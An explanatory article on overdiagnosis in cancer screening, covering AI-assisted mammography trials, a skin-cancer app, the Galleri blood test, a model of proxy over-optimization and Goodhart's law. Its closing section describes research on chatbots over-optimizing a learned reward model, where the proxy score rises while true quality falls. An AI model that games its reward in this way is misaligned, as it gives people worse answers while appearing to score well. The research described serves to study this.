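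MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to check that a new procedure is not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI passed. This result is valuable for programs short of radiologists, because it means they can cut readings by almost half without a large rise in missed cancers.

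The MASAI trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Its confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and a difference at least as large as the observed one would often arise by chance even if AI had no effect (*P* = 0.41). Yet Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) announced a 12% reduction, and the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez told the center that it was a clinically relevant improvement. That may prove correct, but MASAI was too small to confirm it. If AI cuts interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

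### Why sensitivity rose

Gommers and colleagues also reported that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and this difference was statistically significant (*P* = 0.031). They calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

Standard reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Extra detections raise sensitivity even if they do nothing for patients. If AI had found the same 338 cancers but the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. About 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points gained would therefore have appeared even if all 76 extra cancers were indolent.

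Finding indolent cancers raises a test's measured sensitivity, because the ones it misses cause no symptoms and are never counted. A missed progressive cancer, by contrast, may cause a lump within two years and lower the measured sensitivity. If radiologists in the control group had found 1,000 more indolent cancers, their sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 93.1% without any benefit to the women.

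The trial's in situ cancers also show the weakness of sensitivity as a measure. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers from the totals leaves about 7 in situ interval cancers in the AI group and 4 in the control group. Sensitivity for in situ cancer was therefore about 91% with AI and 92% without it. Radiologists working with AI found about 50% more in situ cancers than those working without it, even though the 92% figure suggests that the latter found nearly all of them. Most of the in situ cancers that standard reading missed had evidently caused no symptoms within two years.

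### What kinds of cancer AI added

When the MASAI researchers published early results in 2023, some experts worried that AI might be finding relatively harmless cancers. Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening at Queen Mary University of London, addressed this concern in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial*. He said fears of overdiagnosis would lessen if the cancers in the trial's two groups had a similar mix of grades and biological subtypes.

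Hernström and colleagues later published this information and argued that most of the additional cancers mattered. AI did not detect more low-grade DCIS, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed. Of the 21 extra cases of DCIS, 12 were high-grade, a kind that often becomes invasive. The other nine were intermediate, and the researchers acknowledge that these could add to overdiagnosis. AI also found more invasive cancers of aggressive subtypes, including 16 triple-negative cancers compared with 6 in the control group. Triple-negative cancers lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target.

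This is a reasonable reply, but the point about low-grade DCIS adds little support. Each group had only three such cases, so the trial could not have detected even a doubling in their number. Low-grade DCIS was also too rare to account for much overdiagnosis under either reading method.

Grade I invasive cancers are a larger concern. They have the least abnormal-looking cells and tend to grow slowly. Radiologists found 100 of them with AI and 67 without it, an increase of 49% (95% confidence interval 9% to 103%). The next table compares the cancers found by standard reading with the additional ones in the AI group.

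| Type of cancer | Found by standard reading | Additional with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In situ | 45 (17%) | 23 (30%) |
| Invasive, grade I | 67 (26%) | 33 (43%) |
| Invasive, grade II | 118 (45%) | 10 (13%) |
| Invasive, grade III | 29 (11%) | 6 (8%) |
| Invasive, not graded | 3 (1%) | 4 (5%) |

Almost three-quarters of the additional cancers were in situ or grade I, compared with 43% of those that standard reading found. By Duffy's standard, this is some cause for concern, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters were overdiagnosed. Many grade I cancers eventually cause harm, and half of the women in the trial were under 54, so a slow cancer could have decades to progress.

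The share of additional cancers that were in situ is also uncertain because the numbers are small. It was about half in the 2023 analysis of the first 80,000 women, but less than a third in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become better at working with the software, but chance could also explain much of the change.

### Separating lead time from overdiagnosis

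The AI group had about 65 more cancers in total than the control group. Some of the extra cancers would have been diagnosed later without AI, and others may be overdiagnosed. The cancers' subtypes are the best clue to the proportion of each. Luminal A is the subtype of invasive breast cancer with the best outlook, and other subtypes are more likely to appear between screens.

| | Found at screening, AI vs. standard | Interval cancers, AI vs. standard | Total, AI vs. standard |
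|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancers other than luminal A | 98 vs. 77 | 43 vs. 59 | 141 vs. 136 |
| All other cancers (mostly luminal A and in situ) | 240 vs. 185 | 39 vs. 34 | 279 vs. 219 |

Among the more dangerous subtypes, screening with AI found 21 more cancers, and 16 fewer appeared in the next two years. The two differences are similar in size, as expected if AI brought forward diagnoses that women would soon have received anyway. Gommers and colleagues also see the fall in aggressive interval cancers as a sign of benefit. The difference of 16 has a margin of error of about 20, so it could be due to chance, but it is the most encouraging result in the trial.

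There was no such offset among all other cancers. Screening with AI found 55 more of them, and there were slightly more interval cancers than in the control group. Nearly all of the surplus is therefore slower-growing cancers. Two years is too short to show whether those cancers would have progressed.

A rough calculation shows that interval cancers in that time provide little evidence about whether the additional cancers were progressive or indolent. Ryser and colleagues estimated that progressive breast cancers have an average silent period of 6.6 years. If the chance of that period ending is constant over time, about 26% of such cancers would cause symptoms within two years. AI would therefore have prevented about 20 interval cancers if all 76 additional cancers were progressive, and none if all were indolent. The observed reduction was 11, with a margin of error of about 26, so it is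 compatible with both extremes.

MASAI covered only one screening round, a limitation also noted in AJMC, so the women's later mammograms will give more information. If AI found progressive cancers early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round. But a lower count would not rule out overdiagnosis, because standard readers might find similar indolent cancers in the control group two years later. Both groups would then have the same total number of cancers, even though AI had led to some women receiving an unnecessary diagnosis sooner.

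The size and stage of those later cancers would be more informative. If AI catches progressive cancers early, the control group should have more large tumors and more cancers that have spread than the AI group at the next round. If AI mostly finds indolent cancers, both groups should have about the same number of advanced cancers. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnieEurope (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that the team plans to study the next round and the long-term effect on advanced cancers. The comparison will get harder if the region starts using AI for all women, since the control group would then be screened with AI too.

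Lång's team is also running the software on the control group's old mammograms. This could show what happened to women whom AI would have rated as high risk but radiologists did not recall. If many of them later developed symptoms, AI would have found dangerous cancers sooner. Those who stayed well could have had indolent cancers or no cancer, and without a biopsy nobody could tell which.

### The German PRAIM study

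*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of AI in routine breast screening. It covered 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. With AI, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 women compared with 38.3.

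Two radiologists read every mammogram in the German program, and each could choose whether to use AI software made by the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged more than half the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist was about to classify one as normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

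The safety net led radiologists to change their assessment of 1,077 examinations in the AI group. They recalled 541 of the women examined and diagnosed 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. DCIS made up 30% of the cancers found this way, compared with 17% of those in the control group.

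PRAIM was not a randomized trial, and radiologists' choices about when to use the AI software made the groups hard to compare. Many used it to read examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis to adjust for which radiologists had read each mammogram and whether the AI software had tagged it as normal.

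The adjustment changes the results considerably. Before it, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of only about 8%, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000). The researchers tested their method in several ways, including a placebo analysis in which AI should have had no effect, and found almost none. Still, the size of the benefit depends on their statistical model, whereas random assignment would have made the groups similar from the start. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

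AI increased detection in both studies, but the kinds of additional cancer it found differed. The table gives the change per 1,000 women screened.

| Change with AI | MASAI | PRAIM, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Invasive cancers | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| In situ cancers | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recalls | +1.5 | −1.0 |

In PRAIM, DCIS accounted for more than half of the additional cancers. Its detection rate rose by 68% (95% confidence interval 30% to 117%), while the increase in invasive cancer was too small to distinguish from chance. Grade I invasive cancers rose by 30% and grade III cancers fell by 29%, but both changes were barely statistically significant. There is no obvious reason why AI would make radiologists miss high-grade cancers, so the fall may be due to chance or a remaining difference between the groups. These figures give more cause for concern about overdiagnosis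 than MASAI's.

Eisemann and colleagues raise this concern themselves. They suggest that some of the additional DCIS would otherwise have been diagnosed later as invasive cancer, and they expect two to three years of follow-up to show whether interval cancers fall. They also propose following the women from more than 1,100 examinations in which a radiologist rejected the safety net's alert, because later diagnoses would help to show which alerts had been correct. Even so, they call for urgent efforts to include AI in screening guidelines based on the results they already have.

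Smaller studies suggest the effect depends on how radiologists use the software. Hernström and colleagues cite a Swedish study and a Hungarian study in which AI increased detection by only 4% to 5%. In a Spanish study of 11,998 women, detection on standard mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000. But recalls also rose, from 6.2% to 6.6%, and the comparison group came from earlier years.

### Britain's EDITH trial

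A much larger British randomized trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to about 30 screening centers. It has £10 million in public funding. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the National Health Service will invite nearly 700,000 women.

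According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the researchers will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three procedures. On some days, two people will read each mammogram as usual. On others, AI will replace the second reader and look for cancers the first may have missed. On the rest, AI will read each mammogram first, and its score will determine whether one or two people read it, much as in MASAI.

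The two main outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. The researchers will treat one additional cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, a threshold they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each group, AI could meet the cancer threshold by finding 220 more cancers, even if all were indolent.

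Other planned measurements would help detect that problem. The researchers will record the size, type and grade of each cancer, and count both the interval cancers over three years and the cancers radiologists find at each woman's next screen. These results will come after the main analysis, which the researchers plan to do before they have data on interval cancers. Health officials could therefore face pressure to expand AI screening before they know what happened to the women after their first screen.

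Britain screens 2.1 million women a year for breast cancer, which prevents an estimated 1,300 deaths annually, according to *Britain Launches Large AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Trial* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, doctors would at first diagnose about 2,100 more cancers a year. That number would probably fall in later rounds, because the first round with a more sensitive test also finds cancers that have built up over several years. Zhang also reports that the health service will change its procedures only if AI proves as safe and effective as current practice.

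Women in the EDITH trial receive little information about overdiagnosis. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that AI may lead to more recalls, anxiety and a very small additional dose of radiation. It lists increased cancer detection as a possible benefit but does not mention that some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

### Tests on old mammograms and extra MRI scans

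Google has also tested its software on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services in Britain, with 39 months of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% versus 95.2%). It also flagged 25% of the cancers that later appeared between screens.

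These sensitivities are far below MASAI's, but the readers weren't necessarily worse. Counting more of the later cancers lowers the sensitivity of any test, and the figures imply that the researchers counted about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with fewer than 7 in MASAI's control group. British screens are three years apart, so 39 months is long enough to include cancers found at the next screen.

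Testing AI on old mammograms helps in studying overdiagnosis because nobody acted on the software's results when the women were screened. If the software flagged an indolent cancer that no doctor ever diagnosed, the flag would count as a false positive and lower its specificity. In a trial like MASAI, doctors would biopsy the same cancer and count it as a success. The advantage is only partial, because radiologists may have found some of the indolent cancers at the next screen. Running the software on old mammograms also doesn't show how radiologists would respond to it.

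The Google study included a trial run on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, again without affecting the women's care. The new mammograms differed enough from the older ones that the researchers had to adjust the score at which the software flagged a mammogram. A screening program that didn't notice such a change could recall too many women or too few.

SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports on a Scottish study that simulated several ways of using AI in screening. Such simulations can help a screening program choose how to use AI, but they can't show what happens to patients after an extra diagnosis.

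AI can also select women for a more sensitive test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, some women with a normal mammogram but a high AI risk score also had an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate in high-risk women who didn't have the scan. This suggests that the software can identify women whose cancers mammography misses. However, a more sensitive scan will also find indolent cancers in these women, and the rate of early detection failure doesn't include them.

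### A skin-checking app in the Netherlands

SkinVision is a smartphone app that analyzes a photograph of a spot on the skin and rates the risk of cancer as low, medium or high. Dutch health insurers have paid for it since 2019. By 2021, about 2.2 million people could use it for free, though only about 1% did.

MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* describes an earlier study in which Dutch researchers compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users of a skin cancer app with those of 56,880 other people. The users had more skin cancers and precancerous lesions, but also more harmless growths. People who download such an app are often already worried about their skin, so this comparison could not isolate the app's effect.

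The same team then ran a randomized trial called SPOT. The researchers invited roughly 226,000 adult customers of one health insurer, and 19,009 agreed to take part. They gave about three-fifths of the participants free access to the app for a year and told the others to see their family doctor about any spot that worried them. The table combines results from the trial's preprint, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, with those that lead researcher Marlies Wakkee presented at a 2026 conference.

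| Outcome after 12 months | With app | Without app | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims for benign skin lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% | < 0.001 |
| Any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
| Average cost of skin care per person | €63 | €47 | < 0.001 |

For every 1,000 people offered the app, about 13 more had a claim for a benign lesion. They also had more surgery, and their care cost about €16,000 more in total. The app group had slightly more skin cancer, but the difference could be due to chance. The melanoma figures come from only about 30 people with the app and 24 without it, so the trial could not show whether the app helps find melanoma.

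The preprint attributes the unnecessary care to "overdiagnosis", but most of that care was for lesions that were not cancer, so these cases resemble false positives. They can still lead to worry, scars and cost. If the app caused overdiagnosis of cancer, those cases would be part of the small, uncertain difference in skin cancer. Since melanoma did not rise, that difference would have to come from other types of skin cancer.

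False alarms are hard to avoid when most of the spots people photograph are harmless. The preprint cites four earlier studies of this app, with sensitivities from 57% to 87% and specificities from 27% to 83%. If people checked 1,000 spots and 10 were cancer, the app would flag about 9 of the cancers and 168 harmless spots, even with the best figures from those studies.

The trial may have underestimated the effect the app would have on cancer detection in the general population. Among people who took part, 6.7% were diagnosed with a skin cancer or precancerous lesion, compared with 2.4% of those who ignored the invitation. Wakkee suspects that joining a study about skin cancer prompted people in the control group to have worrying spots checked. That would have narrowed the difference between them and the people given the app.

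In the trial's second phase, both groups get the app for a year, and the researchers then follow them for two more. This will show how people use the app over time, but it will make any extra cancers in the app group harder to interpret, because the control group's cancer total may catch up once they use the app too. As in breast screening, equal totals at the end would not rule out overdiagnosis.

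Wakkee's team is now considering a narrower use for the app, as a first check for people who already want to see a doctor about a spot. In a pilot study of 50 such patients, half said they would stay at home if the app gave a low-risk result. That could reduce unnecessary visits, but it could also delay care for someone whose cancer the app missed. The team is running another study to see what patients actually do.

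### Thyroid ultrasound

No published trial appears to have measured whether using AI to read thyroid ultrasound changes the number of cancer diagnoses, operations or deaths. The software could spare people biopsies by recognizing harmless nodules, but it could also cause more overdiagnosis of the kind seen in South Korea by detecting more small papillary cancers. Studies that only compare the software's answers with biopsy results can't determine the overall effect.

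## What happens when a system optimizes a proxy for the outcome

As screening becomes more intensive, progressive cancers usually make up a smaller share of the additional cancers it finds. The number of cancers found can therefore keep rising after the screening program has begun to do more harm than good.

### A small model of searching harder

Let *s* be the intensity of the search, which depends on how many people a program tests, how often, and how small an abnormality it follows up. At intensity *s* the program finds *P*(*s*) progressive cancers and *I*(*s*) indolent ones. Both numbers grow with *s*, so the count *P* + *I* always rises. The net benefit to patients is

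*bP*(*s*) − *hI*(*s*)

where *b* is the average benefit of finding a progressive cancer early and *h* is the average harm of treating an indolent one. Net benefit peaks where *bP*′(*s*) = *hI*′(*s*). Here *P*′ and *I*′ are the rates at which more searching adds progressive and indolent cancers. Beyond that point, the harm from the extra indolent cancers outweighs the benefit from the extra progressive ones.

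In an invented population with 30 progressive cancers, a screening program finds 24 of them, along with 20 indolent cancers. When it doubles its search, it finds 27 progressive cancers and 120 indolent ones. The total count more than triples, from 44 to 147, but the number of progressive cancers found grows by only an eighth. Because the extra search finds 3 more progressive cancers and 100 more indolent ones, it is worthwhile only if finding a progressive cancer early does more than 33 times as much good as treating an indolent one does harm.

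The formulas *P* = 30 − 6/*s* and *I* = 100*s* − 80 fit both points and fill in the rest of the curve. The table shows net benefit in units of *h*, assuming *b* = 30*h*.

| Search intensity | Progressive | Indolent | Count | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 44 | 700 |
| 1.2 | 25 | 40 | 65 | 710 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 70 | 96 | 710 |
| 2 | 27 | 120 | 147 | 690 |
| 3 | 28 | 220 | 248 | 620 |
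| 6 | 29 | 520 | 549 | 350 |

Net benefit peaks at an intensity of about 1.34, when the program finds about 80 cancers. At intensity 6, it finds nearly seven times as many, but the net benefit is half as large.

The proportion of detected cancers that are progressive is a poor guide to whether a program should expand. At intensity 1, more than half of the cancers found are progressive, but only 1 of the next 21 found by searching harder is. The program's managers can't see this because their records show only the number of cancers found.

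The best intensity depends on *b* and *h* as well as on the test. Removing a mole does less harm than removing a thyroid, so *h* is smaller for melanoma and the peak is at a higher intensity. Better treatment of cancers found through symptoms lowers *b* and moves the peak to a lower intensity. In this example, the peak drops to an intensity of 1.1 if *b* is 20 times *h* instead of 30. A program that was well designed in 1985 could therefore be too intensive today, even if it hasn't changed.

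### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

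Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for large errors. Suppose the number of progressive cancers found varies between tests with a standard deviation of 1, and the number of indolent cancers found varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. A test that finds one more cancer in total than the average test will find, on average, 1² / (1² + 10²), or about 0.01, more progressive cancers. Picking the test with the highest count is almost the same as picking the one that finds the most indolent cancers.

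In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a proxy and an outcome holds over the proxy's usual range but fails when someone pushes the proxy beyond that range. When doctors found thyroid cancers by feeling the neck, most of the tumors were large enough to be harmful at least sometimes. Ultrasound let Korean doctors detect smaller tumors, which are common and hardly ever kill.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Patients whose cancers are diagnosed early live longer, but if a region meets England's early-diagnosis target by diagnosing more indolent cancers, nobody lives longer as a result.

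Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal for their own ends. The Korean clinics that sold thyroid scans came closest to this, since they earned the fee whether or not the patient benefited. But pathologists confirmed that the cancers were real, and many of the doctors probably believed they were saving lives.

Screening clearly shows the regressional, extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law, none of which involves cheating. Overdiagnosis can grow simply because people keep raising a measure that was once informative.

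### How medicine tests a proxy

Medical researchers have a formal criterion for whether a proxy, or surrogate endpoint, can stand in for deaths. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) starts from the statistician Ross Prentice's definition, under which an intervention should affect the true outcome if and only if it affects the surrogate. The whole effect on deaths must therefore pass through the surrogate, which is essentially impossible to verify.

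A weaker requirement is easier to check. Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which group the patient was in should tell them nothing more about the risk of death. For stage at diagnosis, this would mean

Pr(death | stage, screened) = Pr(death | stage, not screened)

Early-stage cancer fails this test when there is overdiagnosis. Suppose 100 people in the control group have early-stage cancer and 10 of them die. In an otherwise identical group, screening finds an additional 100 indolent cancers and prevents no deaths. The screened group has 200 early-stage cancers and 10 deaths, so an early-stage patient's risk of death depends on which group they are in, at 10% in the control group and 5% in the screened group.

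Webb and colleagues therefore advise against using early-stage diagnoses as an endpoint. They point to two trials of chest X-rays, in which screening led to more lung cancer diagnoses but no fewer deaths. The proportion of cancers too advanced for surgery fell in both trials, but the number of such cancers did not.

The leading candidate proxy is the number of late-stage cancers per person in each group, usually stages III and IV. Finding more indolent early cancers can't lower this number. But the number can fall without benefiting patients if treatment works no better at the earlier stage. Webb and colleagues also warn that blood tests may mainly detect early tumors that shed DNA because they are already aggressive. Diagnosing such a tumor at stage II instead of stage III might not change when the patient dies.

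Another option is to predict deaths by applying known death rates for each stage to all the cancers in each group. Overdiagnosis then makes screening look worse, because every extra cancer adds to the predicted deaths. For a large European trial of prostate screening, this method predicted the 21% fall in deaths almost exactly. For the American National Lung Screening Trial, it predicted a 10% fall, half the fall seen in the trial.

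### Does late-stage cancer predict deaths?

Trials that measured both late-stage cancer and deaths give mixed results. The table uses figures from Webb and colleagues.

| Trial | Change in advanced cancer | Change in deaths from that cancer |
|---|---|---|
| European prostate trial | −48% | −21% |
| National Lung Screening Trial | −21% | −20% |
| UK ovarian trial | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

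Deaths can also fall by more than late-stage cancer does. In a study of mammography, advanced breast cancer fell by 24% and breast cancer deaths fell by 41%. The same reduction in late-stage cancer can therefore accompany quite different changes in deaths, depending on the type of cancer.

In 2024, researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer published a comparison of 41 randomized screening trials in *JAMA*. According to The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, screening significantly reduced late-stage cancer in 13 of the trials, but in 62% of those (8 trials) it did not significantly reduce deaths. In 44% of the trials where screening did reduce deaths (apparently 4 of 9), it did not significantly reduce late-stage cancer. The link between reductions in late-stage cancer and in deaths was strong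 for lung cancer but poor for bowel and prostate cancer.

Those mismatches look worse than they are, because trials record fewer deaths than late-stage cancers, which makes a reduction in deaths harder to detect. Suppose screening cuts both by 20%, and a trial's control group has 400 late-stage cancers and 150 deaths. The screened group would be expected to have 320 and 120. The difference in late-stage cancers is about three times its standard error, which is statistically significant. The difference in deaths is only 1.8 times its standard error, which isn't. The trial would count as a mismatch even though the surrogate predicted the reduction in deaths exactly.

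*Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, a later meta-analysis of 57 trials, avoided this problem by comparing the sizes of the effects. The correlation between the effects on late-stage cancer and on deaths was 0.69 overall (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84). It was 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer. In 56 of 61 comparisons, the estimated effect on deaths was within the confidence interval for the effect on late-stage cancer.

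That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a small trial has a wide interval that many effects would fit. A correlation of 0.69 means that late-stage cancer accounts for only about half the variation in the effect on deaths (0.69² = 0.48). Late-stage cancer is useful evidence for lung screening, but there is no record of how well it predicts deaths for a new test that looks for dozens of cancers, most of which nobody has screened for before.

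### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, is one example. Tumors release fragments of DNA into the blood, and these fragments carry chemical tags called methylation. The test measures methylation in more than 100,000 regions of DNA. A machine-learning model searches for patterns associated with cancer and predicts where in the body the cancer is.

The NHS-Galleri trial recruited about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England. Everyone gave blood up to three times, about a year apart. The researchers tested the samples from half the participants and stored the rest. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, explains that the researchers hoped for 20% fewer diagnoses at stages III and IV across 12 cancer types chosen in advance.

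*Effect of Screening with Multicancer Early-Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found no reduction in late-stage cancer diagnoses. The rate in the tested group was 1.03 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14), which rules out a fall of more than 8%. For stage IV alone, the rate was 0.86 times that in the control group (0.74 to 1.00), which is borderline statistically significant.

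If stage IV fell by 14% while stages III and IV together rose by 3%, stage III must have become more common. The rise would be about 20% if the two stages were equally common to begin with. Some of those patients may have had a cancer that would otherwise have reached stage IV, and they may well benefit. Combining the two stages hides any such benefit. Others may have had a stage III cancer that would otherwise have been found after the trial's follow-up ended.

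The total number of cancers helps show how much of the extra detection was early diagnosis. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives figures for all cancer types, and the second row is derived from them by subtraction.

| | Galleri group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by screening | 1,173 | 290 | +883 |
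| Found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 | −646 |
| All cancers | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 883 extra screen-detected cancers were offset by fewer cancers found in other ways, such as through symptoms. This is much more encouraging than the Korean thyroid data and suggests that most of the cancers Galleri finds are progressive. The other 237 (with a margin of error of about 164) are a mixture of overdiagnoses and cancers that would have surfaced later. Participants had been followed for a median of only 17 months after the third test, so it is too early to tell how many there are of each.

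Both University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* and a press release from GRAIL (2026) emphasized stage IV cancers. GRAIL reported reductions of 22% in the second round and 26% in the third, but the 14% reduction over the whole trial is the fairer figure. Later rounds are worth examining because a first test can't prevent cancers that are already advanced. However, the first round also finds some stage IV cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed in later rounds. Counting only the later rounds treats those cancers as prevented, when doctors had already diagnosed them in the first.

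Even a real fall in stage IV cancer might not mean fewer deaths. In the UK ovarian trial, stage IV diagnoses fell by 25% (95% confidence interval 2% to 42%), but any effect on deaths was too small for the trial to detect.

*First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the blood test missed about two-thirds of cancers. It gave a false positive to fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer, and about half of those who tested positive had cancer. These figures are respectable for a test of this kind, but they measure only how well it predicts a diagnosis.

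A screening test can also affect people who never take it. In *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, Ranji describes a study of nearly 2 million patients investigated for suspected cancer. During the first year, delayed diagnoses became more common in the regions that took part in the trial, relative to those that didn't. Ranji attributes this to people with positive results competing for the same scanners and specialists. That is probably not the full explanation. If half of the positive results led to a cancer diagnosis, the trial produced only about 1,700 positive results in three rounds, compared with nearly 2 million patients investigated. The trial could have strained hospitals in other ways, or the regions may have differed for unrelated reasons. But counting late-stage cancers among participants would not detect delays for other patients, and national screening would produce far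 more positive results.

### How long to wait for an answer

GRAIL argues that waiting for mortality data also does harm. GRAIL's *An Assault On Cancer Screening Will Not Win The War on Cancer* says that about 70% of cancer deaths come from types with no recommended screening, and that health systems introduced breast, cervical and colon screening before the mortality studies were complete. If a test works, each year of delay leads to deaths that it could have prevented. The company also told The Cancer Letter that a test will probably be obsolete by the end of a 10- to 20-year trial.

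Mortality trials have to be large and long. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* notes that the National Lung Screening Trial enrolled over 50,000 people and followed them for more than seven years, even though lung cancer is a common cause of death. Late-stage cancer also matters apart from mortality, because its treatment is usually harsher and more expensive. And health systems already accept faster evidence when they replace a test with a better version of it. A newer stool test for bowel cancer replaced an older one without its own mortality trial, because earlier trials had shown that finding those cancers saves lives.

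GRAIL's essay partly responds to a different demand, that screening should reduce deaths from all causes. GRAIL fairly objects that most people die of something other than the cancer in question, and those deaths would hide any benefit. That objection doesn't apply to counting cancer deaths.

Lori Minasian of the US National Cancer Institute has a partial answer to the problem of tests becoming obsolete. These tests change mostly in the software that interprets the measurements. If researchers store the raw measurements and the blood, they can later run newer software and compare the results with what happened to the patients. The institute also wants a trial in which several tests share one control group, so that researchers can add new tests as they become available.

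Faster endpoints correlate imperfectly with deaths, and relying on them could also make a test's effect on deaths harder to measure. Etzioni, Gogebakan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and defining screening benefit in a new era*, worry that doctors will adopt a test based on early results, before reliable mortality data arrive. People in a trial's control group could then get the test too, which would make the two groups harder to compare. In an American trial of prostate screening, more than 80% of the control group had a PSA test, which may explain why the trial found no benefit. If millions of people buy a blood test because it reduces stage IV cancer, it will be hard to recruit or keep a control group that doesn't use it.

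Computer modeling can't fully make up for the missing data on deaths either. Before the trial reported, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* simulated it under a range of assumptions. The reduction in late-stage cancer, the surrogate, varied nearly fourfold, from 6% to 23%, while the reduction in five-year cancer mortality varied only from 6% to 9%.

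Opinion on Galleri remains divided. Levin-Scherz quotes an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that answered "an unambiguous 'no'" to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. Vohnoutka, in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works*, reports that an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration voted that the test's benefits probably outweigh its risks, though members admitted that key evidence was missing. In October 2026, as the agency moved toward approval, Anthony Letai, director of the National Cancer Institute, said the data didn't support widespread use (The Cancer Letter, *Letai*, 2026).

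The trial is also a good example of a useful proxy. The researchers chose a main outcome that extra indolent cancers couldn't improve, and Galleri didn't meet it. The test would have succeeded if they had chosen early-stage diagnoses, which rose by 16%.

### Over-optimization in AI training

AI developers face the same problem when they train chatbots. They want answers that people would judge to be good, but asking a person about every answer would be too slow. So they collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

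In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a system optimizes a proxy for too long. They needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, then optimized a chatbot to score well on the proxies. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

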